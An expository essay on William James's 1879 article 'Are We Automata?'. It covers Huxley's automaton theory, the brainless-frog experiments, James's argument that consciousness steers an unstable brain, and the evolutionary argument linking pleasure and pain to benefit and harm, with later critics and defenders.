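# William James's "Are We Automata?" (1879) and the causal power of consciousness

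## The automaton theory and the reasons given for it

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away and feels pain. People naturally suppose that the pain helps cause the movement, but the nerves and muscles might produce it on their own, with the pain merely accompanying it. The American psychologist and philosopher William James defended the first view in *Are We Automata?*, published in the journal *Mind* in January 1879. His chief opponent in the article was the English biologist T. H. Huxley, who had declared in an 1874 address at Belfast that human beings are "conscious automata".

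James (1842–1910) later became famous as a founder of scientific psychology and of pragmatism. At the start of 1879 he was an assistant professor of physiology at Harvard with a medical degree, and he had published his first substantial articles only the year before. Leary (2013), in *A Moralist in an Age of Scientific Analysis and Skepticism*, records that he set up the first American laboratory of experimental psychology in 1875 and signed a contract for a textbook in June 1878. The textbook, *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took him twelve years. Its fifth chapter reworks the *Mind* article and adds some of his best replies to defenders of the automaton theory.

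Huxley and James would have agreed that the first jerk of the hand from the stove is a reflex, a movement that results from a nerve path between a sense organ and a muscle, without any decision. They would have disagreed about the cry, the cold water and the person's later care near stoves. James held that the pain has causal efficacy in these later responses, meaning that it changes what the brain and body do. He called this view the Common-Sense theory.

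### The theory as its holders put it

The opposing view was called the conscious-automaton theory, or automaton theory for short. Its holders said that events in the brain cause behaviour and also cause or accompany feelings, but that feelings cause nothing physical.

The philosopher Shadworth Hodgson compared feelings to the colours on the surface of a mosaic, and events in the nervous system to its stones, which hold one another in place without any help from the colours. James dated this "decisive step" to 1870, but Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, quotes an 1865 book in which Hodgson already wrote that the action of the brain produces every state of consciousness and that no such state produces the next.

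The comparison that lasted comes from Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), which likens consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive. The engine sounds the whistle, but the whistle has no effect on how the engine runs. On this account, the feeling of willing an act is a "symbol" of the brain state that causes the act.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford described two series of events, one physical and one mental, that run in parallel without interfering. If a man feels a chill and runs, Clifford said, then strictly speaking the nervous disturbance that accompanied the chill made him run. In a passage that James reprinted, Clifford mocked anyone who names "a man's will" as the link between the chilled skin and the moving leg. He compared this to imagining a railway train whose front and rear carriages are coupled only by the friendly feelings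 of the stoker and the guard.

The three men held slightly different views. Huxley thought the brain causes feelings, much as hammering heats an iron rod. Clifford held that mental and physical events do not act on each other, though he was willing to say that one mental event produces the next. Hodgson denied even that. In his version, the brain event that accompanies hearing good news causes a second brain event, and joy accompanies the second event but is not caused by the news. James treated these views as a single theory, which was reasonable for his purpose because all three men denied that a feeling ever moves a muscle.

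He also thought that many of the theory's critics had not grasped how much a person must accept to believe it, so he applied it to a hard case, the manuscript of *Hamlet*. According to the theory, someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings completely could explain why his hand made each mark, including the crossings-out, without mentioning his thoughts. A biographer could also give a full account of Shakespeare's thoughts, but that account would not explain any of the marks.

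The automaton theory allows that animals and people have feelings. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes had claimed that animals were machines that ate without pleasure and cried without pain. Huxley agreed that animals were automata but thought they had feelings, though he conceded that nobody could positively refute Descartes on this point. He argued that complex natural phenomena do not appear suddenly, and that other vertebrates have, in a less developed form, the part of the brain on which human consciousness depends. Descartes had also exempted human beings, whose higher acts he credited to a rational soul. Huxley held that, as far as he could judge, the reasoning that applied to the frog applied to people too.

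Philosophers now call the automaton theory epiphenomenalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, doctors in the late nineteenth century used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it. In 1890 James wrote that on the automaton theory consciousness would be an "epiphenomenon", an inert spectator, and Klein believes that he was the first to apply the word to the mind. James's chapter doesn't use "epiphenomenalism", and Klein reports that neither James nor his opponents used it in print, although the encyclopedia credits James with that word too.

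The automaton theory has two main rivals. Interactionism is the view that mind and body are distinct and that each affects the other. James's Common-Sense theory is a form of it. Physicalism is the view that mental states are physical states. A physicalist can say that the pain of a burn is a brain state, and so can move the hand as other brain states might. Neither Huxley nor the James of 1879 held this view. Both regarded a feeling as distinct from the nerve process that accompanies it, but they disagreed about whether feelings could have physical effects.

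### Frogs and a wounded sergeant

Huxley's evidence came largely from frogs with part or all of the brain missing. The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger began this work in 1853, and *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes Pflüger's best-known experiment as later textbooks taught it. The experimenter hangs up a brainless frog, touches its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid, and notes which foot the frog uses to wipe the acid off. After washing the frog and waiting five minutes, the experimenter cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog then tries another foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface, apparently choosing a new means to the same end.

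Before discussing the frog, Huxley considered a man whose spinal cord has been severed in the middle of the back by an accident. The man cannot move his legs at will or feel anything in them, even a pinch or a burn. Yet if someone tickles the soles of his feet, his legs draw up as vigorously as they did before the accident. The irritation travels along the sensory nerves to the cord and then along the motor nerves to the muscles, which contract in the right order and with the right force to pull the feet away. Huxley concluded that the cord below the injury can produce purposive movement without consciousness.

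Huxley expected that a frog whose spinal cord had been cut across would also feel no pain from a little acetic acid on the skin of its side, below the cut. Yet the frog lifts the leg on that side and rubs the acid off. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog after a while turns the other leg across its body and rubs with that. Huxley remarked that a whole frog with the power of reason could not act more purposively.

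A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres, the foremost part of the brain, can do much more. Huxley repeated the physiologist Friedrich Goltz's experiments on such frogs and got the same results. The frog may live for months or even years. It sits still, seems to see and hear nothing, and will starve unless someone puts food in its mouth. But when it sits on a hand that slowly turns over, it shifts its forefeet to the edge, climbs as the slope increases, balances on the edge, and ends up sitting on the back of the hand. If someone irritates its hindquarters when it is on a table with a book between it and the light, it jumps to one side of the book, though it otherwise behaves as if blind.

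As a human parallel, Huxley cited a case that the French physician Mesnet published in July 1874. Sergeant F. had been shot at the battle of Bazeilles, in the Franco-Prussian War. The bullet fractured the left side of his skull, and the right side of his body was paralysed for a year. He recovered almost completely, except that every fifteen to thirty days he entered a peculiar state for fifteen to thirty hours. In that state he walked about, ate, smoked and dressed as usual, but he showed no sign of pain when given strong electric shocks or pricked with pins, and he drank vinegar as readily as water.

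During one of these episodes he began a letter to his general, recommending himself for a medal. He was writing on a pile of ten sheets, and after a line or two someone pulled the top one away. He looked slightly surprised but went on writing on the next sheet as if it were the same one. The same thing happened with other sheets until he reached the fifth, on which he wrote only his signature. He then looked up to the top of this nearly blank page, moved his lips as though reading the letter over, and made corrections where the faulty words would have been. Mesnet also put a screen between the man's eyes and his hands. The writing soon became illegible and stopped, so light reaching the eyes must have helped to guide the pen, but this does not show whether the sergeant had any experience of seeing.

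Huxley admitted that little of this was proof. He wrote that nobody can strictly prove the presence or absence of consciousness in anything but himself. He could not show that the sergeant felt nothing, and could say only that the frog experiments made this a fair assumption. He even granted that logic could not refute someone who believed that the severed part of a spinal cord has its own consciousness but cannot make it known to the brain. These admissions leave the case weaker than the experiments make it look. The sergeant's supposed unconsciousness is inferred from the frog's, the frog's is inferred from that of the injured man's spinal cord, and the injured man can report only what reaches his brain.

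Even if nerve tissue can carry out purposive acts without consciousness, it does not follow that consciousness is idle in an animal that has it. A man can cross a familiar room in the dark, but his eyes still guide him when the lamp is lit. To support the inference, Huxley said that the frog hops and swims "quite as well" without consciousness as with it, and that he saw no evidence that feeling influences movement. But by his own description the frog never moves unprompted and starves beside its food, so it has lost something important. The operation cannot show whether losing consciousness caused these deficits, because on Huxley's view it removes the hemispheres and consciousness together.

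### Reasons for the theory, and James's replies

James accepted the frog results, which he knew well as a physiologist, but he attacked the step from them to the theory, starting with the argument from continuity. Physiologists believed that every thought, down to its finest shade, has a matching event in the brain. If the spinal cord can produce intelligent behaviour by mechanism alone, then the hemispheres, whose machinery must be as intricate as thought itself, should be able to produce the rest of intelligent behaviour in the same way. The hemispheres would then be a machine like the cord, but with many more reflexes.

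James answered that able people had used the same argument in the opposite direction, from higher nerve centers to lower ones. Pflüger and his English ally G. H. Lewes reasoned that because consciousness accompanies intelligent action in the human hemispheres, the frog's spinal cord, which also acts intelligently, must have a lower sort of consciousness. James wrote in 1890 that continuity lets one "level up or level down", and he expected such arguments to "eat each other up to all eternity".

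Lewes supported levelling up with an experiment in which he cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the frog, the front legs crawled and dragged the hind legs behind them. When he irritated the rear, the hind legs tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that anyone who takes the stillness of the hind legs as proof that they have lost all power of will must say the same of the front legs, which are still connected to the brain. Klein calls the general form of this argument the mechanist's dilemma. Whatever outward sign of feeling or will a physiologist picks, Lewes was confident of finding it in a brainless frog. The physiologist must then either credit the brainless frog with feeling or stop treating the sign as evidence of feeling in healthy animals.

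The philosopher Rudolph Lotze suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned these responses before the operation. That is hard to believe of every case. If an experimenter lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same odd position to wipe the acid away, a movement few frogs can have practised. Klein concludes that no experiment could have decided whether purposive behaviour is a sign of consciousness, because each side could accept every result. Most physiologists nonetheless agreed with Huxley by 1900, which Klein explains by saying that the search for reflex mechanisms had proved a fruitful way to do research. That success is a good reason to adopt the method but only a weak reason to believe that feelings have no effects.

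A sense of the gulf between mind and matter lay behind the appeal to continuity. A pain and a movement of molecules seem as unlike as any two things can be, which can make them seem to belong to separate orders, neither affecting the other. James said he felt this gulf more strongly than Huxley or Clifford did, but he thought that people moved from "very different" to "independent" out of taste. Men trained in laboratories wanted to reason about matter without bringing in feelings, and James had heard one biologist call on scientists to protest against any mention of consciousness in their investigations. He called this an aesthetic demand and set another against it, the wish for a single world in which each thing affects its neighbours. The two demands are equally respectable, but neither is evidence for how mind and matter are related.

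James could have pressed harder against the argument that mind and matter are too unlike for feelings to cause brain events. Huxley held that brain events cause feelings, and said we understand how this happens as much or as little as we do in any other case of causation. He therefore could not rule out causation in the other direction on the ground of unlikeness alone. Clifford could use the argument more consistently because he denied causation in both directions, but he then had to explain why mental and physical events correspond. James did press this point in 1890, against the British psychiatrist Charles Mercier. Mercier had advised students to accept that mind and matter are absolutely separate and yet invariably go together, and told them that half their difficulties would then be behind them. James replied that half their difficulties would be "ignored."

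Mercier also gave the most vivid argument for the theory. He argued that if the idea of food makes a man carry food to his mouth, the idea must change how molecules in the grey matter behave. If a nervous shock is about to break a group of molecules apart, the idea could prevent it only by strengthening the force that holds them together. Mercier asked his readers to picture the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules, and said it was impossible.

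James agreed that nobody can picture how an idea could act on matter. He replied that since David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, it has been just as hard to picture anything binding two molecules. Hume had argued that we observe one event following another but never a tie that compels it to follow. James described a careful physicist as content with laws that give the distances between molecules as functions of one another and of time, without claiming to see what enforces those laws. He concluded that someone who accepts causes in physics that can't be pictured has no right to reject ideas as causes because they can't be pictured either.

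This removes Mercier's objection, which was all James needed it to do. But it does not show that ideas are comparable to physical forces, because physicists had laws of the kind James described, while nobody had a law connecting the thought of a beefsteak with any motion. James himself did not explain how consciousness might act on nerve currents.

### A theory that James had once held

James had once favoured the automaton theory himself. In a footnote to the *Principles* he recalled that in 1869, while a medical student, he began an essay defending it. He meant to show that Herbert Spencer, Alexander Bain and nearly everyone else who wrote about the brain kept inserting feelings into the chain of physical causes. He stopped when he saw that his view was "a pure conception" with no proofs.

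Leary gives a later date and describes an 1872 manuscript that editors have titled "Draft on Brain Processes and Feelings". In it James offered the theory as a plausible hypothesis. He wrote that nerve currents pull against one another until one prevails, much as a kite darts about in the wind before it suddenly dives, and that what we call a decision is only the feeling of that tension and its release. Leary connects the draft with an 1889 letter in which James remembered having "excogitated" a conscious-automaton theory. James may have written two separate pieces, or he may have put the date too early when he looked back after twenty years. The two differ somewhat in aim, since the essay he remembered attacked other men's confusions, while the surviving draft answers the objection that some features of thought cannot depend on nerve action.

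Leary also shows that James had a personal stake in the matter. In April 1870, during a long depression, James resolved in his diary to believe in free will. In 1873 he told his father that he felt much better, mainly because he had given up the notion that all mental disorder must have a physical basis. A reader could suspect wishful thinking, though James did at least tell a friend, in the month the article appeared, that free will does not follow from giving consciousness causal power.

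James did not claim that the arguments so far had settled anything in his favour. He wrote that the automaton theory and the Common-Sense theory were both "conceptions of the possible", and that it was unscientific to assert either dogmatically. People's experience of acting on their feelings could not decide between the theories, because automaton theorists already dismiss that experience as misleading, so James turned to circumstantial evidence. He reasoned that consciousness had evolved gradually in the animal series, as useful organs do. He therefore looked for its use, first in steering an unstable brain and then in the match between what feels good to an animal and what benefits it.

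## James's case that consciousness steers an unstable brain

To find a use for consciousness, James first considered what a complicated brain does badly. If consciousness has the power to correct that fault, he reasoned, then it probably evolved because it does so. The argument fills most of the 1879 article, and its steps are these:

1. Consciousness evolved gradually in the animal series, as useful organs do.
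2. Organs that evolve in this way have uses, so consciousness probably has one.
3. A simple nervous system is reliable but responds to few things. A complex one can respond to almost anything but is erratic.
4. Consciousness always compares several possibilities and favours the one that suits some interest.
5. If consciousness has causal efficacy, it therefore supplies the steadiness that a complex brain lacks.
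6. Consciousness is most developed in the animals whose brains most need steadying.
7. Consciousness therefore probably has causal efficacy, and the automaton theory is probably false.

Some steps in James's argument are much weaker than others. In 1890 he said that people generally accepted that consciousness increases as one goes up the animal kingdom, but that this "would be hard to prove".

### Reliable brains and flexible ones

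James drew the contrast between simple and complex nervous systems from laboratory physiology. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres, he reported, croaks once for each pinch under the armpits and stops swimming as soon as a stick touches its hands. An intact frog may leap, croak, sink, swim or swell up without moving, and the physiologist cannot predict which. Human beings are even less predictable, because their response to a sight or sound depends on mood, recent experience and whatever considerations happen to come to mind.

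James thought the 
higher brain's great advantage was its looseness, which lets an animal adjust its conduct to very small changes in its surroundings. But an organ that slight impressions can sway must be unstable. He compared it to a mountain ridge where a falling raindrop may run down either side. He called this a dilemma, because a nervous system can either react infallibly to a few things and fail to adapt to the rest, or react to endless small differences and often react wrongly. He described the higher brain as a "happy-go-lucky, hit-or-miss affair", as likely to do the crazy thing as the sane one.

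James thought dreams showed such a brain at work. He attributed their chaotic imagery to uneven nutrition in different parts of the brain, and asked what protects a waking person from the same random influence. He answered the objection that sleep is a special state by citing *Le Sommeil*, in which the French writer Maury linked dreams to the many irrelevant images that also cross the waking mind. Most of these images vanish at once, but now and then one bears on a person's main pursuit and becomes an invention.

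James moved too quickly from "unpredictable" to "random". A stranger cannot predict which way a commuter will turn at a junction, but the commuter isn't turning at random. The physiologist may fail to predict what the whole frog will do only because he does not know what it has seen, what it remembers or how hungry it is. The same doubt applies to the raindrop, whose path James called accidental only in the sense that its causes are too small to notice.

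### Loading the dice

James compared the acts of a higher brain to dice thrown forever. Unless someone loads the dice, the highest number will turn up no more often than the lowest, and James suggested that consciousness loads them.

James gave no figures for his image of loaded dice, but an invented example shows what it implies. Suppose a brain can discharge in six equally likely ways, only one of which is useful. The chance of the useful discharge is 1 in 6. If consciousness makes that discharge five times as likely as each of the others, its chance rises to 5/(5 + 5), or 1 in 2. An act that needs three useful discharges in a row would then succeed on average once in 8 attempts instead of once in 216.

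A more flexible brain needs heavier loading. If only one of a hundred possible discharges is useful, giving it five times the weight of each of the others makes its chance only 5 in 104, or about 5 per cent. An even chance requires 99 times the weight. This fits James's idea that the most elaborate brains need the most consciousness.

James wrote that all the images and impulses come from the brain and that consciousness "only alters the proportions". Even an act of free will could only strengthen an idea that the brain had already supplied. He compared consciousness to a physicist's finger on a vibrating plate sprinkled with sand. The plate can produce countless patterns, and the pressure of the finger determines which one the sand forms.

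Altering the proportions is a physical effect, even if it sounds like a modest power. If James was right, the actual frequency of each discharge in a brain would differ from the frequency calculated from physics alone whenever consciousness was at work, whereas Clifford's view implies that the two would never differ. Nobody could make this calculation in 1879, and nobody can make it for a human brain today, so both men went beyond the evidence.

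### Interests and selective attention

Calling one discharge "useful" presupposes a goal, and James denied that the physical world contains any: "Matter has no ideals." In purely physical terms, it is no better for an animal's carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen to form a living body than a dead one. Nor is the brain of the German chancellor Bismarck physically better than that of a suicidal maniac, since each produces its own result perfectly. For James, something becomes good or bad only when some consciousness takes an interest in it, as a king would in preferring Bismarck's brain, or a maggot in preferring the suicide's.

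In the 1890 version James applied this to survival. A physiologist can say that an animal's organs must work in a certain way if it is to survive, but this is only an onlooker's hypothesis about the future. The same organs would contribute equally to the animal's death if circumstances changed. An animal that wants to live turns the hypothesis into a command that survival *shall* occur.

One can accept all this and still doubt that a brain needs consciousness to steer it. Biologists can now describe usefulness without assuming that anyone wants anything. On a definition that Klein quotes, a trait has a function if it raised its bearers' fitness by doing a certain thing and is common for that reason. The heart's function is to pump blood, whether or not anyone cares about staying alive. James could rightly reply that fitness in this sense is only a fact about what happened. But as he accepted,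 natural selection needs no ideal to guide it in order to preserve brains that tend to keep their owners alive. So his point about ideals may explain why survival matters to an animal, but it does not rule out physical causes alone making the animal good at surviving.

James then needed to show that consciousness does what a steersman does. He pointed to selective attention, in which the mind picks out one item and suppresses others. In 1879 he traced this selection from simple perception up to moral choice. He later complained, in the chapter on attention in the *Principles*, that the English empiricists from Locke to Spencer had hardly mentioned selective attention.

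A square table-top seen from an angle usually casts an image on the eye with two acute and two obtuse corners, yet the person sees a square. According to James, the mind has chosen one of the many images the table can produce, the one with four right angles, as the table's real shape, and it treats the others merely as signs of that shape.

James's moral example is a drunkard trying to reform, with a glass in front of him. The man can think of the drink as medicine, as only lager beer, or as a way of marking the Fourth of July. Each description captures something true about the act. If he instead keeps thinking of it as drunkenness, he has probably already won the struggle. For James, the moral effort is to choose the right name for the act and keep attention on that name.

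These examples show that attention selects things to serve interests, but not that all selection requires consciousness. James began his survey with the sense organs, which respond to only some vibrations, and he attributed this to the structure of their nerve endings. In a footnote he denied that a magnet compares filings when it draws iron out of a heap, because there is no proof that the brass filings "appeal to it at all". This distinction between sorting and choosing is reasonable, but it means that we cannot infer a conscious comparison just from seeing one item taken and the rest left.

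### Hesitation, injury and resisted impulses

James supported the argument with observations about when consciousness is strong and when it fades. It is painfully intense when several courses of action are open, as before a dangerous leap, and it fades in habitual action, where the nerve paths are well worn. One would expect this pattern if the purpose of consciousness were to steer action, since automatic acts do not need steering.

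The observation itself has held up well. As people practise a task, the frontal and parietal areas involved in deliberate control usually become less active, and circuits through the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, contribute more. Some psychologists still connect consciousness with difficult choices. Graziano and Morsella (2019) discuss Passive Frame Theory, according to which consciousness contributes to complex, adaptive action, where many sources of information can influence what a person does.

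An automatist can accept the same facts. When nerve processes compete, the brain is more active for longer and in more places, and this activity might produce a more vivid feeling without the feeling helping to settle the competition, just as a steam-whistle may sound louder at high pressure without helping the engine pull its load. James anticipated this sort of reply in a footnote. He allowed that the distress of a blocked nervous discharge might be only a "passive index", at least in an act as habitual as breathing, but said that this need not hold for hesitant acts. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether feeling influences hesitant acts.

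James made a bolder argument from recovery after brain injury. A locomotive with a damaged valve keeps running wrongly, but a brain that has lost a part works badly at first and then improves from day to day, until even a practised observer may notice nothing wrong. James found this natural if a mind was present to notice each error and press for its correction, and hard to understand otherwise. He added in a footnote that this argument might be "dangerous to urge too dogmatically", since nervous energy might simply drain into other channels. In 1890 he also granted that some of the recovery was undoubtedly due to "inhibitions" passing away, meaning that the injury had temporarily suppressed parts of the brain without destroying them.

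His caution was wise, because much of the recovery now has a physical explanation. After a stroke, swelling goes down and undamaged regions that had stopped working start again. Surviving nerve cells grow new connections, and other areas can take over some of the lost functions. Practice helps, and patients usually practise with conscious effort, so James's supporters can still count consciousness among the causes. But the repeated movements might reshape the brain through the nerve signals they send back, whether or not conscious effort contributes. The brainless frog also finds a substitute when it loses a foot, wiping off acid with the other one, and Huxley thought it did so without feeling.

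James also pointed to people who resist their strongest impulses. He expected the materialist to say that attention merely follows the strongest disturbance in the nerves. He replied by citing people who struggle to get rid of a tedious tune that their brains keep repeating, and people with murderous urges who voluntarily enter an asylum to escape them. He argued that these people would give in if the strongest nervous tendency always won.

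This is a good reply to anyone who says that attention goes to whatever is most insistent. It is less effective against a careful automatist, who can say that the fear of committing murder also has a basis in the brain, and that this brain process proved stronger in the end. To answer him, James would need a way to measure the strength of the two nerve processes independently of which one prevailed, and he had none.

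### Could the brain load its own dice?

James's argument assumes that a flexible brain would behave more or less at random without help from consciousness, but learning could also guide it by physical means. In the invented brain with six equally likely discharges, suppose that each time the useful discharge leads to food, a signal from the stomach adds one unit to that discharge's weight. After four successes, its weight has risen from 1 to 5 and its chance from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2. This is the same loading as before, and we can describe it without mentioning feeling. Natural selection could have a similar effect over generations by preserving animals whose brains are biased from birth towards food and away from danger.

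James thought that chance and selection alone would be too slow, since they might take ages to produce a brain "both complex and secure". But he did not estimate how long it should take, and he gave little attention to the possibility that brains evolved the means to correct themselves.

Showing that consciousness would help steer an unstable brain also doesn't show that it does, because something else could do the steering. James's own account of the mind makes this possibility hard to rule out. He described the items that consciousness compares as the "subjective aspects" of nerve processes. So when the drinker dwells on the thought of drunkenness, a nerve process accompanies the thought, and that process could itself suppress the ones that would move his hand towards the glass. Attention would then occur in the same circumstances and have the same results, even if the feeling did nothing.

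James thought nerve processes could not do this alone because, as he had written in an 1878 article, he could find no mechanical or chemical counterpart to the brain's tendency to focus on small points. In 1879 he suggested that the puzzle would disappear if consciousness could affect the brain. His argument relied on what physiology had not yet explained. Physiologists have since found that nerve cells inhibit one another, which allows a slight advantage for one pattern of activity to grow until it suppresses competing patterns.

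The facts about attention, hesitation and recovery support James much less than he supposed, because the automatist can also expect nearly all of them. This does not prove that the automaton theory is true.

### The inheritance of habit

Biologists would now reject one argument in the 1879 article. James believed, as he said naturalists then generally did, that habits could become hereditary. If consciousness trained an animal's brain in useful habits, its offspring would inherit a brain already inclined towards them. Over many generations the nervous system would become less and less able to stray from these habits, and evolution would take far less time. James sketched how a primitive polyp might have acquired an eye by attending to the effects of light on its skin, though he called such speculation "rather cheap".

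Biologists gave up this idea after the German zoologist August Weismann attacked it in the 1880s and genetics later supplied a different account of heredity. A pianist's children do not inherit the skill she gained through practice. This undermines James's claim that consciousness speeds up evolution by passing on its training, which was his best answer to how an unstable brain could have become dependable in the time available. His claim that consciousness guides an animal during its own life is unaffected. According to Closer To Truth's *No Hard Problem in William James's Psychology*, a scholar named Witham reads James as saying that reflective experience identifies adaptive behaviour and retains it as reflexes for future use. This process requires an animal to inherit only the ability to form habits.

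Learned behaviour can also influence evolution without being inherited. In *The Influence of Darwin on Theory of Knowledge and Philosophy* (1909), the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin called Spencer's reliance on inherited habit the weak point of his system. Baldwin described a process in which animals first adjust by trial, and selection later fixes a matching bodily structure. For example, animals that learn to eat a new food survive long enough for selection to favour those born with better teeth for it. This restores some of the speed James wanted, but it works for any kind of learning, conscious or not, so it gives no special support to a role for consciousness.

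### Concessions, revision and a recent defence

At the end of the article, James listed some doubts. He thought that people who smile at calling consciousness an "organ" might have a sound instinct. He also allowed that better knowledge might show that an unstable brain can still produce acts that are appropriate on average over the long run. This is his most serious concession, because his whole argument depends on the brain's instability, and learning and natural selection could produce such an average. He still preferred the Common-Sense theory because he thought "fragmentary probabilities" drawn from detailed facts deserve more trust than sweeping principles.

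When James reworked the article for the *Principles*, he kept the dilemma and the dice analogy but cut the passage on inherited habit and the closing list of doubts. He did make some new admissions elsewhere in the chapter. He wrote that how consciousness might act on nerve currents "must remain at present unsolved", and he adopted the language of common sense provisionally, until someone gave a deeper metaphysical account. The later version is tidier and sounds more confident, but it contains no new evidence that an unguided brain would go astray.

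Alexander Klein gives a more favourable account of the argument in *Consciousness Is Motor* (2025). According to Klein, James held that consciousness evolved to regulate behaviour and does so by making evaluation possible. Part of James's evidence was that vertebrates without hemispheres are worse at evaluating different means to a goal. The New Books Network's summary of the book, *Alexander Klein, "Consciousness is Motor"*, adds that purposive action, for James, requires the ability to entertain "absent" sensations, meaning future ones.

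In an interview with Marshall, in *William James, Where All Consciousness Is Motor*, Klein explained that, on James's view, every idea tends to produce movement. A person lying in bed may think of getting up for work and also of how pleasant the warm blanket feels, and the two ideas inhibit each other. Consciousness regulates action by allowing the person to hold both ideas at once and evaluate them. The will then suppresses one so that the other can lead to action.

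On this reading, the argument depends less on the claim that an unguided brain resembles a set of dice. A brain could be quite orderly and still do better if it could compare future outcomes before acting. But many philosophers now distinguish using information to guide behaviour from what it is like to have an experience. An epiphenomenalist can agree that comparing outcomes guides behaviour and deny only that how the comparison feels contributes anything. Klein told Marshall that James would reject the distinction, since James thought consciousness existed to start and guide behaviour. If the distinction is sound, however, James's steering argument supports the causal power of comparison and leaves open whether feelings have any.

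## Why pleasure goes with benefit and pain with harm

The argument from the unstable brain is open to the reply that a brain process does the steering and the feeling merely accompanies it. Near the end of the 1879 article, James gave a shorter argument that concerns feelings directly, and philosophers now discuss it more than the first. It starts from the fact that what harms an animal usually feels bad and what benefits it usually feels good. Starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds, poison and lack of sleep are unpleasant, while eating when hungry, resting when tired and exercising after rest are pleasant.

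James thought that if feelings affect behaviour, natural selection could explain why pleasure goes with benefit and pain with harm. In his example, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effects, natural selection cannot favour an animal that suffers when burned over one that enjoys it, as long as both pull away. In that case, James saw no reason why burning could not give "a thrill of delight" and breathing cause agony. The only other explanation he mentioned was a harmony between feeling and benefit built into the world in advance, which he expected the scientific defenders of the automaton theory to reject.

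Drunkenness is an obvious exception, since it is harmful but many people enjoy it. James replied that the exceptions concern experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Fick, who remarked that if every river ran with alcohol, either people would hate it or natural selection would have given them nerves that could take it safely. The same reasoning covers X-rays, which were unknown in 1879. A harmful dose causes no pain at the time, but our ancestors had no X-ray machines, so natural selection would not have made such a dose painful.

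Breathing raised a harder problem, because James had allowed that the agony of suffocation might be only a symptom of a blocked nervous discharge. He replied that this explanation applies only to habitual acts, that hunger and sleepiness are not blocked movements, and that breathing may have become automatic under the guidance of feeling in earlier generations. The appeal to earlier generations fails because acquired habits are not inherited. The point about hunger is better, but it shows only that a law about blocked discharges is too narrow. An automatist might propose a broader law, for instance that any brain state that drives an animal away from something feels unpleasant.

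### From Spencer to Popper

James credited the evolutionary explanation of pleasure and pain to Herbert Spencer. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Spencer speculated that evolution must have tied pleasant feelings to beneficial conditions and painful ones to harmful conditions, whatever their physiological basis. Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, notes that writers often trace the argument against epiphenomenalism to the 1870 edition of Spencer's *Principles of Psychology*, which appeared four years before Huxley's address.

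But James went beyond explaining pleasure and pain by natural selection and used that explanation against the automaton theory. Klein even counts Spencer as a supporter of the theory, though its supporters could not consistently use Spencer's explanation. James made a similar complaint about the theory's supporters in general. He wrote that the only considerable attempt to explain how pleasures and pains are distributed was Grant Allen's *Physiological Aesthetics* (1877), and that Allen's reasoning depended entirely on pleasures and pains having effects.

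The biologist George Romanes may have reached the argument independently in 1882, and Besedin finds it in Russia by 1889, in a work by the philosopher Lev Lopatin. The philosopher Karl Popper revived the Darwinian attack on Huxley in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. Popper argued that a Darwinian should regard the mind as something like a bodily organ, with pain perhaps serving as a warning signal. He also argued that epiphenomenalism cannot explain in Darwinian terms how consciousness evolved, because it gives consciousness no biological function, and he called this argument "decisive".

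It isn't, because it needs the premise that useless features do not evolve. Mørch (2017), in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, points out that this premise is false, since a useless feature can spread along with a useful one. James's argument does not need it. He could allow that a useless consciousness might exist and still think it remarkable that its pains and pleasures fell in the right places. Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out his reasoning in four steps, which in plain words are these:

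- **J1.** Approaching things that benefit us is mostly pleasant, and approaching things that harm us is mostly unpleasant.
- **J2.** If pleasantness and painfulness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain J1.
- **J3.** If they do have effects on behaviour, natural selection can explain J1.
- **J4.** So the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

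This comparison does not prove that feelings have effects. Robinson stresses that theories on which they do may have other problems that outweigh their advantage here.

### Could the match be a by-product?

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave the standard reply to the evolutionary argument in 1982. A polar bear's thick coat evolved because it is warm. The coat is also heavy, which does the bear no good, but a coat that warm is bound to be heavy. Jackson suggested that feelings may likewise be useless by-products of useful brain processes. Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini developed this reply in 2015. (The Robinson who reconstructed James's argument is William Robinson.)

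Klein thinks this reply underrates James, who knew about by-products and had a way of recognising them. In the *Principles* James judged that the paralysing fear of heights was probably an "incidental peculiarity of the nervous system". People differ enormously in how strongly they feel it, and it does more harm than good in a species whose body is well suited to climbing. Vital pains differ in both respects, since nearly everyone finds a burn painful and the pain goes with something worth avoiding.

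Klein adds that biologists treat complexity and precision as signs of adaptation, sometimes before they know what a trait is for. They long believed the pecten, an intricate structure full of blood vessels in birds' eyes, was an adaptation, although they had no good account of its function. Klein's example of precision is an Australian triggerplant. When an insect lands on the flower, a column swings up and dabs the insect with pollen. This works only if the column has the right length and weight and the petals have the right shape.

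He finds the same two signs in Allen's survey of pains. Allen listed dozens of them, from bunions to amputations, and their order of severity hardly varies from person to person. The worse pain usually goes with the greater threat to the body. Passing a gallstone, for example, hurts more than having chapped lips. Feelings also match specific needs, as when low blood sodium brings a craving for salt. Klein concludes that this pattern very probably evolved because the feelings themselves affected survival.

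An epiphenomenalist can answer that the complexity comes from the brain. An animal needs brain states that vary with the severity of an injury in order to protect a broken leg more carefully than a plucked scalp, and natural selection can shape those states through their effects on behaviour. If some law of nature makes the stronger states feel worse, then worse injuries will hurt more even if pain itself has no effect on behaviour.

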